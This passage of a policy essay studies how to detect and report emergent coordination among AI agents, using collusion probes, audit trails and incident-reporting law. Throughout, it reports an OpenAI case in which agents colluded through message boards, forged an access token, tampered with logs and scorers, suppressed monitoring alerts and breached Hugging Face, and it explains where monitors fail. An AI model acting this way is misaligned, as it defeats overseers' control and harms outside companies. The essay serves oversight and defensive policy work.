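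Monitors can also count how often agents mention other agents across a population. If agents that are supposed to work alone go from mentioning others in one transcript in 10,000 to one in 100, staff should investigate even if each mention looks harmless. OpenAI has used a similar approach on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, assess whether the model's behaviour was responsible, and group the results into common themes.

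The method depends on models continuing to reason openly. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning text, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still acting on them. Operators of the websites and services that agents use usually can't see the reasoning text. OpenAI claims that its newer monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it bases this on a review done with hindsight. Independent tests have also found gaps in monitoring coverage, so a developer should measure how much of its agents' activity the monitors cover.

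### Looking inside the model

If agents keep their plans out of the text, a developer can still examine the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in that activity. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports that its best probes had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a monitor ranks a random colluding case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In simulated auctions, *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) combined internal activity with a measure of influence and scored 0.993 when all the agents used the same model, but 0.854 when they used different ones.

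These scores may greatly overstate how well a probe would detect emergent coordination. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran 2,500 simulated committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to push the group towards a particular decision. Other agents received the same instructions but refused to follow them. The published kind of probe could not tell these refusers from colluders. A better-trained probe separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the text the model was processing. The probe had mostly learned to detect instructions to collude, which are absent when coordination is emergent.

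The table shows the share of collusion attempts each monitor caught before the committee voted, with thresholds set so that 1% of honest discussions trigger an alarm.

| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Published kind of probe | 6% |
| AI judges reading the public discussion | 10% to 25% |
| Better-trained probe, which mostly detects the instructions | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% |

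The judges did badly partly because no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal before the vote in 57% of attempts. The probe trained on free choices is the most relevant to emergent coordination, because all the agents in its training data had the same instructions, but it missed more than half of the attempts.

Detectors can also flag agents that coordinate for honest reasons. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector, which looks for unusual internal activity. It flagged 88% of colluding agents, but also 85% of agents that refused and 76% of those coordinating honestly.

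One part of their method could be useful with almost any score for individual agents. When nobody knows how many agents are involved, a scan statistic compares every possible group *C* with everyone else:

*S*(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|others|)

Suppose six agents have scores of 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The two high scorers together give *S* = 3 / √(1/2 + 1/4) ≈ 3.5. Either one alone gives about 2.2, and adding a third agent gives about 2.4, so the scan picks out the pair. The best candidates for each group size are the highest scorers, so a computer can search a large population quickly. The scan can't correct a bad score, so if the score mainly reflects a faulty task, the scan will find the agents with that task.

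Probes also require access to the model, which an outside website or a rival company won't have. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need this access, for agents belonging to different organisations. It also works out conditions under which any detection of this kind must fail.

### Three hundred false alerts

A monitor can be accurate on each check and still overwhelm the people who use it. Suppose it makes 10,000 checks a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and real coordination occurs once in 30 days. Between one real event and the next, staff would receive

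10,000 × 0.001 × 30 = 300

false alerts. Even if the monitor never misses a real event, only one alert in 301 is genuine. At half an hour each, the false alerts would take 150 hours of work. At the 1% rate in Mohsin and Rahman's table, there would be 3,000 of them.

Requiring a second test to confirm each alert helps if that test makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 90% of real events and 5% of false alerts. Staff would then have to investigate about 18 confirmed alerts to find one real event. But a faulty task could cause a spike in writes, similar wording and closely timed actions, and these would then count as one piece of evidence rather than three. A better second test would be to rerun the agents alone or hide the shared files from some of them, because a faulty task would still produce the same behaviour.

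## What should be logged, and who should hold the records?

To find out whether a shared file influenced an agent, an investigator has to know whether the agent opened it, and few services record this. Financial regulators had a similar problem in 2010, when explaining the Flash Crash took almost five months, partly because the evidence was scattered among exchanges and brokers. They decided that the United States needed a single audit trail, a time-stamped, linked record that lets investigators reconstruct the actions of many parties. The industry finished building it in 2024 and is still arguing about who should run it.

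### Following an order from firm to firm

US regulators used to rely heavily on "blue sheets", questionnaires that brokers filled in on request. These became electronic in the late 1980s, but the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that they cover only completed trades. They omit orders that a trader places and then cancels, as Sarao did with futures. Some exchanges kept fuller records, but investigators had to convert them into one format and could not reliably match records that shared no identifier.

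The Consolidated Audit Trail tracks every order for US-listed shares and options from the broker that receives it to the trade or cancellation that ends it. Each firm gives the order its own identifier and reports the identifier that links it to the next firm. For example, a broker might record an order as A17 and pass it to a second firm, which records it as B52 and sends it to an exchange as X90. The reports link A17 to B52 and B52 to X90, and the central database gives all the events one common identifier.

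A separate code follows the customer. The broker converts the customer's social security number into an interim code, and an isolated part of the system converts that code again. The same number produces the same final code at every broker, so a regulator can follow one person's trading without seeing a name. The second conversion matters because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values. A thief who knew how the first conversion worked and could test a million numbers a second would get through all of them in

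10⁹ / 10⁶ = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents at different brokers and end up with several codes.

Linked records also need synchronized clocks. Brokers must keep theirs within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. If each of two clocks can be wrong by *e*, the order of two events is certain only when their recorded times are more than 2*e* apart. For two brokers, that is 100 milliseconds, which is too coarse to establish which of two trading programs acted first if one reacted to the other within a few milliseconds.

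The audit trail is designed to help reconstruct a crash afterward rather than stop it. Firms report by the morning after a trade, but regulators may wait six days for corrected and linked data. It also leaves out futures, so it would not have included the E-mini orders at the start of the 2010 crash.

Since January 2018, EU laws known as MiFID II have required order records to include a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one that carried it out. A firm must use a different code for each algorithm and never reuse one. Germany had introduced a similar code for algorithms in 2014. Trading venues keep the order records for five years and provide them to national regulators, but the EU has no single database of all orders.

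With these tags, an investigator can tell whether a burst of orders came from one of a firm's programs or from ten. But each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms that bought the same program will report it under different codes. This gap would matter a great deal with AI agents, because thousands of companies may use the same model.

### Fourteen years and $248 million

The SEC proposed the audit trail on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, according to SEC commissioner Uyeda (2023). It adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the industry's plan in November 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019 and reported that the system was complete in July 2024.

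In 2016 the SEC had estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, after some savings. However, the system had also received far more data than anyone had planned for. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and by 2024 the real number was 154 trillion. If the two counts are comparable, the expected cost per million records was

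$55.8 million / 14.6 million ≈ $3.82

while the 2025 budget, at the 2024 volume, comes to

$248 million / 154 million ≈ $1.61

So each record cost less than half of what the SEC had expected, but the total cost overran because there were more records than expected. Anyone designing a similar system for agents should therefore decide very early which events to leave out.

Brokers and exchanges have also fought over who should pay for the audit trail. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) quotes SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and investment banks, complaining that the funding plan put over 80% of the cost on brokers. A federal appeals court threw out that plan in 2025. In March 2026 the SEC approved another, which divides the fees equally among exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers, but stops the system from billing brokers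 after March 2028. Opponents challenged the new plan in court the same month.

The original design would have put customers' social security numbers, birth dates and addresses in the database. The SEC dropped these requirements in stages, and in January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete the names and addresses they had already collected. A regulator who needs a name now has to ask the broker. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that some groups still called the system's threat to privacy "Orwellian". According to Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support*, industry groups also wanted the personal information already collected to be destroyed. A class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to order the system.

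On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the rule that created the audit trail (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The system would continue, but the SEC would own and operate it with money from Congress, and exchanges and brokers would send it substantially the same data as before (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control* (Randall, 2026) describes the change as an end to decentralised governance. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

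SIFMA had asked for almost exactly this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, blaming the existing structure for cost overruns and insular decisions. It is hardly neutral, since its members would no longer pay the fees if the SEC took control. Almost no one in the dispute now doubts that regulators can link orders across firms. They argue about who owns the record, who pays for it and whose names are in it, and the same arguments would arise just as quickly over a record of AI agents.

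### The same fields for agents

Most of the fields in the market records have a counterpart for agents.

| Field in an agent's record | Counterpart in markets | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Order identifier | Separates copies of a model that share a login |
| Responsible party | Customer code | Leads to someone who can stop the agent |
| Model version and instructions | European algorithm code | Shows whether agents had a common reason to act alike |
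| What the agent read | None | Shows what could have influenced it |
| What it wrote to shared places | Order sent to another firm | Shows how it could have influenced others |
| Event that triggered the action | Link to the previous firm's identifier | Connects separate actions into a chain |
| Time | Synchronised clock | Shows which action came first |

The log could identify the responsible party by a code, as the American system does for customers, with the name available on request. The developer needs to assign each model version a code that is the same for every customer. If each company made up its own code, as European trading firms do, investigators could not tell that a thousand apparently unrelated agents were copies of one model, and they might mistake correlated behaviour for coordination.

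What an agent read is the hardest part of the log to fill in. Order records don't include the prices a trading program looked at before it acted, but investigators can often make a good guess because many firms watch the same few prices. Agents' reading is more varied, so it is harder to guess. Agents also read far more than they write, so logging all of it would be expensive and intrusive. A reasonable limit would be to log an agent's reading only where another party's agent could have changed the text, as in a shared folder or public wiki.

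Software can record which message, tool result or scheduled start came just before an action, and which files the agent had open. It cannot establish which of these affected the action, so it is easy to overstate what triggered it.

Timestamps can be less precise than in financial markets because agents act more slowly. Clocks accurate to a tenth of a second would put most events in the right order, and ordinary synchronisation over the internet achieves that accuracy.

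Two log entries that seem unremarkable could become significant. Suppose companies A and B use the same package server, and each logs its own agents. A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its content, so it changes if the content does.

| Field | Entry in company A's log | Entry in company B's log |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 10:14:03.120 | 10:14:41.870 |
| Run and step | A58, step 12 | B07, step 30 |
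| Responsible party | P31 | P76 |
| Model version | M4.1 | M4.1 |
| Read | Package list | File 418, fingerprint c91e |
| Wrote | File 418, fingerprint c91e | File 419, fingerprint 5d20 |
| Triggered by | Failed download | Opening file 418 |

Company A sees that an agent saved a small file when a download failed. Company B sees that an agent opened one file and saved another. Neither entry would worry anyone, and each log may contain thousands like it. But the fingerprint of file 418 is the same in both logs, so B's agent read the file that A's agent had saved. B's agent then saved file 419 less than 39 seconds after A's agent saved file 418. If A's agent opens file 419 next, the two are probably exchanging messages. They might still be doing something innocent, such as repairing a broken package, but staff now have two files to read instead of thousands.

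### What the records of 2026 left out

The German wikis did not record what the agents read, and their record of what the agents wrote was incomplete. According to collusion.wiki, DseWiki saved only edits longer than 64 characters, and another wiki saved only those longer than 100. A few deleted pages are therefore lost.

A limit like that is meant to save space, but it can remove early signs of coordination, because a message board may start with short notes. The first message on OpenAI's package server was "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", which has 30 characters apart from the filename. DseWiki would have kept such a note only if the filename had more than 34 characters.

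The wiki's records also did not reliably identify agents. Some agents connected through rented cloud servers or through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, and some impersonated the site's moderators. A name that an agent chooses for itself helps readers follow a conversation but is poor evidence of who is responsible.

The investigators of OpenAI's second message board had many more records, with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million board entries. But the transcripts had only approximate start and end times for each run and none for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the action times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of sandbox resets.

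To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, which is good for a record nobody had designed for this purpose. But the copy of the board did not include files the agents had passed through outside services.

The AI agents that did most of the reading used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of this went to the board entries and experiments. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues also worried that the analysis agents adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could not rule out deliberate deception by a model that had itself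 taken part in the attack. A second reading by another developer's model would be a sensible check, particularly if investigators first planted known events in the transcripts to see how many it found.

The records may also have been inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, while OpenAI stated in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if the transcripts and those logs are separate records, but they conflict if the records are the same. An outsider would need access to both the transcripts and the logs to find out. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

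The safest response is to keep at least one log that the agents cannot reach, and to have each service they contact keep its own. The American audit trail collects reports from both the firm that sends an order and the firm that receives it, so a false report from one should not match the other's. If an agent's transcript shows one request and the package server logged another, the mismatch is a reason to investigate before anyone knows which record is wrong.

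### Joining records that belong to different organisations

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest case, one organisation controls every agent and can combine its own logs. OpenAI was in that position with the package server. In what they call federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment under agreed rules, as in a marketplace. Open environments, such as the public web, have no central authority, and the company that deployed an agent cannot implement most of the necessary controls.

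Even within one company, reviewers may not see how agents' actions connect. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that when one agent's work triggers another's, the screens people use to approve or review actions may show each agent's steps separately rather than as one chain.

People currently match records between companies by hand, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did on 20 July. This worked quickly because both companies were already looking for an intruder and the traces were distinctive. Besides the stolen credentials, both had found the same third-party account that the agents had used for storage. Two companies whose agents had only edited the same document would have no reason to contact each other.

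Voluntary sharing would leave large gaps. Suppose the companies behind half of the agents on a service pool their logs. If the agents meet at random, both sides of an exchange will be in the pool only

0.5² = 25%

of the time. With 90% of the agents covered, the figure is still only 81%. The operator of the service, by contrast, can log both sides of everything that happens there. In a federated environment, the operator is therefore the natural holder of the record, and the rules of membership can require every agent to carry an identifier.

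In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of a system an identifier, so that someone affected by its actions could tell it apart from other copies and look up relevant information about it. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats identifiers as part of a larger set of shared systems, including ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company and ways to undo harmful ones. A shop or website could refuse agents without identifiers, which would give companies a commercial reason to adopt identifiers before any law requires it.

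OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already does something similar by signing its web requests with a cryptographic key, which lets a website verify where they came from. This is much better than a username, but it identifies the product rather than the individual run. It also doesn't help with agents that were never supposed to write to the website, such as those on the German wikis. And a volunteer moderator is unlikely to install software that checks signatures.

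Identifiers can also help agents coordinate. The package server's visible downloads and DseWiki's list of recent edits, both logs of a sort, helped OpenAI's agents find one another. A new audit trail that agents could read would give them another very convenient way to do this, so the identifiers should be visible to the people who run the service and hidden from the agents that use it.

On the open web, the nearest thing to a central vantage point may be the developer's own record of outgoing traffic. A list of the sites its agents contacted would have shown that thousands of them had turned to an obscure wiki for help with a test, which no single website's operator could have known. Such a record covers only one developer's agents. Each developer could regularly send a neutral body a list of little-known sites to which unusually many of its agents had written, with the counts and nothing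 else, so that the body could find places where agents from several developers meet. No such arrangement exists, and it would miss agents that people run on their own computers.

The EU AI Act does not fill this gap. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to log events automatically, and the companies that provide or deploy them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agent that orders supplies or writes software will often fall outside that category. The Act also doesn't require common identifiers or a record of an agent's contact with other companies' agents, so two companies could both comply and still have logs that can't be linked. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for many systems, to as late as December 2027.

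Keeping logs for six months would have covered the 82 days between the first file on OpenAI's package server and the breach of Hugging Face. Six months would be much too short for slow harm like that in the German petrol market, where margins rose about a year after stations adopted the software. The American audit trail keeps most of its data for three years.

### How much should anyone be able to see?

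The privacy objection is stronger for agents than for share trading. A list of someone's trades is sensitive, but a list of what their agent read could include medical questions and private letters. Replacing names with codes gives only limited protection, since the reading itself may reveal who the person is. Fingerprints can also reveal the messages they are meant to hide. If a message is likely to be "yes" or "no", anyone can calculate the fingerprints of both words and see which one matches. Calculating them with a secret key prevents this, but then someone has to hold the key for all the companies whose records need to be matched.

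Companies will also object, reasonably, that a joined record exposes their business. Their customers have reason to object too, because a live record of what every company's purchasing agents were doing could help keep prices high, as Germany's public record of petrol prices may have done. Access should be limited to investigators, or at least delayed until the information is too old for competitors to react to.

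Cost is a weaker objection than the American experience suggests, provided that the record stays small. If 100 million agents each produced 1,000 entries a day about shared places, they would produce 36.5 trillion entries a year. Storing and linking them at the audit trail's rate of $1.61 per million would cost about $59 million. The real figure could be much higher, because agents' actions, unlike share orders, have no standard form. Full transcripts would cost far more, at $300 to have each one read.

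All of this favours leaving the records where they are created, as Europe does with orders, over building one enormous database. Developers would keep the reasoning and transcripts, while operators of shared services would keep the reads and writes. Both would use the same identifiers and clocks and keep the data for a fixed period. An investigator who gave a reason could demand the entries about a particular file, site or run. This arrangement is slow because the records have to be joined on request. Only two and a half days passed between the first message on OpenAI's second board and the breach of Hugging Face, and even the American system, which links everything automatically, would have needed six days.

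## Which early signs should be reported, and to whom?

An investigator who can demand records from several companies still needs a reason to ask for them. A report from one of the companies can provide that reason, but its timing depends on what triggers the duty to report. A harm trigger requires a company to report after people have been hurt or property damaged, while a precursor trigger requires it to report an event that could lead to harm, such as agents using an unsanctioned channel.

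A harm-triggered report always comes too late to prevent the harm it describes. Its last permitted day is

date of the harm + time until the company discovers it + time allowed for reporting

OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the 11 July breach nine days later, so a 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August. If a rule had covered the message board that an internal team saw around 26 May, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the breach and a day before OpenAI began training the model that led the attack.

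Late reports can still protect other companies from the same problem. But reporting rules triggered by harm work badly for tacit collusion, because a petrol price that is a few cents too high never causes a specific incident to report.

### Reporting mistakes in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

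The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, fills that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can send NASA an account of anything that seemed unsafe, and NASA has no power to punish them. Its analysts read the account, remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. They can then alert the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, and add the account to a public database.

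The FAA does not use these reports to penalise the people who wrote them, except for crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the person reported to NASA within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has no other violation in the past five years.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so the promise has persuaded people to report. Nobody can say with confidence how many accidents the system has prevented. People choose what to report, so the database can't show how often a problem occurs, and investigators can't question an anonymous witness months later.

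People can have the data and still not act on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft were less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. An analyst who reviewed only those 85 would have had about two a month to read.

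The NTSB is also the usual model for independent investigation. It can demand evidence but can't fine anyone, and courts can't admit its reports in lawsuits for damages. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately of accidents, and of certain other events even if nobody was harmed, such as a flight control failure, a fire in flight or the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. A crew can recognise these events without knowing the cause. The NTSB's weaknesses are that its investigations often take more than a year, the FAA can reject its recommendations, and it relies on technical help from manufacturers and airlines with an interest in the result.

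### Reporting intrusions at exchanges

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, covers stock exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading systems. A covered company must notify the SEC as soon as responsible staff have a reasonable basis for concluding that a system has been disrupted or intruded upon, or has operated in breach of the law or the company's own rules. It must send a written account within 24 hours. The company may report disruptions and intrusions with little or no effect quarterly instead.

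The company therefore can't wait until it fully understands the event before sending the first notice. In April 2021, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, learned of an intrusion through equipment that staff used for remote access, and took four days to conclude that the effect was negligible. In 2024 it paid a $10 million penalty because its exchanges had not notified the SEC during those four days.

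Companies' notices are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how many failures the rule has prevented. The rule does not cover brokers such as Knight Capital. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to large brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The rule also focuses on faults in each company's own systems, so companies might not have to report a crash in which working programs react to one another. Emergent coordination among AI agents could go unreported for the same reason.

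### What AI laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text published by CounselStack lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
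- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the deception clause can apply before harm occurs.

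A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be very short. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the model was in internal use. Members of the public can also file confidential reports through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

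New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions. Its amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires developers to report an incident to an office within the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it did. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

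One of the EU AI Act's two reporting duties requires providers of high-risk systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for a critical infrastructure disruption. This duty applies to systems on the market, so it would not cover an internal hacking test.

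Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the European AI Office instead. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the deadlines in the accompanying Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must also send a final report, including root causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

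It is unclear whether this duty covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and a research model led the attack on Hugging Face. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which became a commercial product, also took part in the attack.

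Public databases accept a wider range of events but impose no duty to report. The AI Incident Database collects press reports about each case, while the OECD runs a monitor that classifies news stories automatically. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the case as disruption of critical infrastructure, which would mean a two-day reporting deadline if the EU's code used the same label. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, and a site for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure in the legal sense. Both databases depend on someone else publishing first, so neither could have provided a warning before the breach, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July.

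### The rules applied to four dates

These rules can be tested against four events in the OpenAI case: the sighting of the first message board around 26 May, the network scan on 27 June, the discovery of an unauthorised administrator account on 5 July and the breach of Hugging Face on 11 July.

No one died, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so whether the American laws required a report depends on the deception clause. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the breach satisfied that clause. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was probably not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest element to establish was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited.

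OpenAI published more evidence a month later. In June, agents had submitted a forged access token to gain administrator control, and the server accepted it despite its invalid signature. Agents also tried to erase or alter records to fool the automated scorer. Forging a token is arguably a deceptive technique against the developer's controls. But OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, and it is unclear whether deceiving a server or a scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

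The table below shows how the rules, as worded, would apply to the published facts. It is not a legal finding. Each date is the deadline that would have applied if a report had been due.

| Event | California: Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | New York: Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | EU: AI Office, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: team sees the board | Probably not due (10 June) | Not in force (29 May) | Probably not due (31 May) |
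| 27 June: scan traced to agents | Unclear, probably not due (12 July) | Not in force (30 June) | Unclear (2 July) |
| 5 July: administrator account found | Unclear: is a forged token deception, and did the risk increase enough? (20 July) | Not in force; same doubts (8 July) | Unclear: are research models covered, and was this breach serious? (10 July) |
| 11 July: Hugging Face breached, discovered 20 July | State official said the threshold was not met (4 August) | Not in force; same doubts (23 July) | Unclear whether research models are covered; otherwise probably due (25 July) |

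The official was Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, speaking at a legislative hearing on 10 August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports that the office said SB 53 does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Even with a better definition, a report to California on the events of 27 June or 5 July could have met the deadline and still arrived after the breach. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed before the breach for events on all three earlier dates.

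A rule worded like Regulation SCI would have applied more clearly on 5 July, because an unauthorised administrator account is an intrusion whatever its consequences. OpenAI would have had to submit a written report by the next evening, more than four days before the breach. But the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, so their report would have described a compromised server and omitted the agents' coordination.

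*Congress moves at tech pace* describes an early version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in which three of the four reporting triggers required no harm. One was loss of control of a model. That trigger would have strengthened the case for a report on every date, though OpenAI could have argued in May that agents using a login it had given them were still under its control. The bill has since been revised and is not law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

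### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI's plans address coordination more directly than any of these laws. Its technical report describes a framework, still in development in August, that will list behaviours staff must escalate and the response each requires. These behaviours include "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination", attempting to cross a security boundary, and getting around another company's security controls. The message board seen in May would have met the first description even though nothing had broken.

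OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps work, agents would stop within about an hour of detection, compared with the five and a half hours that passed on 19 July before responders began stopping the test runs. OpenAI is also building a system to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

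The pause rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It would have required a pause on 27 June if OpenAI had rated that alert as severe. But OpenAI decides what counts as severe. After many harmless cases of coordination, staff may start rating new ones as less severe, a pattern known as the normalisation of deviance. An outside body that received a count of alerts at each severity level could notice such a shift.

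These reports also stay inside the company, but the people who most need an early report may work at another affected company. In July, for example, they worked at Hugging Face.

### Investigations that the company doesn't control

On 28 July, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations into the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's questions include which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the causes in training and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address them.

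METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The most demanding step would be retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour under investigation disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests shorter ones first to establish the basic facts.

The investigation that followed fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues had to work within the scope that OpenAI set and could not run the main model. Fortune (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The magazine called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence.

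METR has a stake in this question. According to its *Updates*, it has raised about $71 million in commitments for work that includes investigating AI incidents, and it depends on companies for access. That dependence is a good reason to give investigators legal powers like the NTSB's, because an investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to avoid criticizing the company. Those powers would be useful before a breach only if early signs were enough to trigger an investigation. An investigation that began on 20 July could only have explained what had already happened.

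### Objections from companies and regulators

Some fear that a broad rule would bury regulators in reports. METR documented 44 incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, to which four companies contributed. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, an office would receive

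10 × 80 = 800

or about three per working day, compared with NASA's 100,000 a year. Better monitoring would raise the number, perhaps a great deal. Regulation SCI deals with this by moving minor events into a quarterly report, and Arnold and Llerena likewise favour periodic reports for events that don't need a rapid response.

Fear of lawsuits is a stronger objection. Axios reported that Alabama had issued a subpoena in August, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. California's attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also draws on OpenAI's own reports, including its disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A cautious lawyer might therefore advise clients to write down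 as little as possible.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. But the suit also makes failing to disclose incidents look risky. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus profits from the alleged violations. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

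Aviation offers a reasonable compromise. A law could stop regulators from using a prompt report as evidence for a penalty but still let them prove misconduct from other records. A company that concealed an event or continued as before would lose this protection. The law should not protect everything a company mentions in a report, because the company could then continue a dangerous practice as long as it kept reporting it.

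Companies also worry about trade secrets. California and New York already exempt these reports from public-records laws, and both states will publish only anonymised summaries, California from January 2027 and New York a year later. This probably protects companies too well. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences a report to the state will have. An annual summary would also be too slow to warn another developer about its package server. A NASA-style alert could state that agents had exchanged messages through folder names, without describing the model. But there are so few frontier developers that people in the industry might guess whose agents they were.

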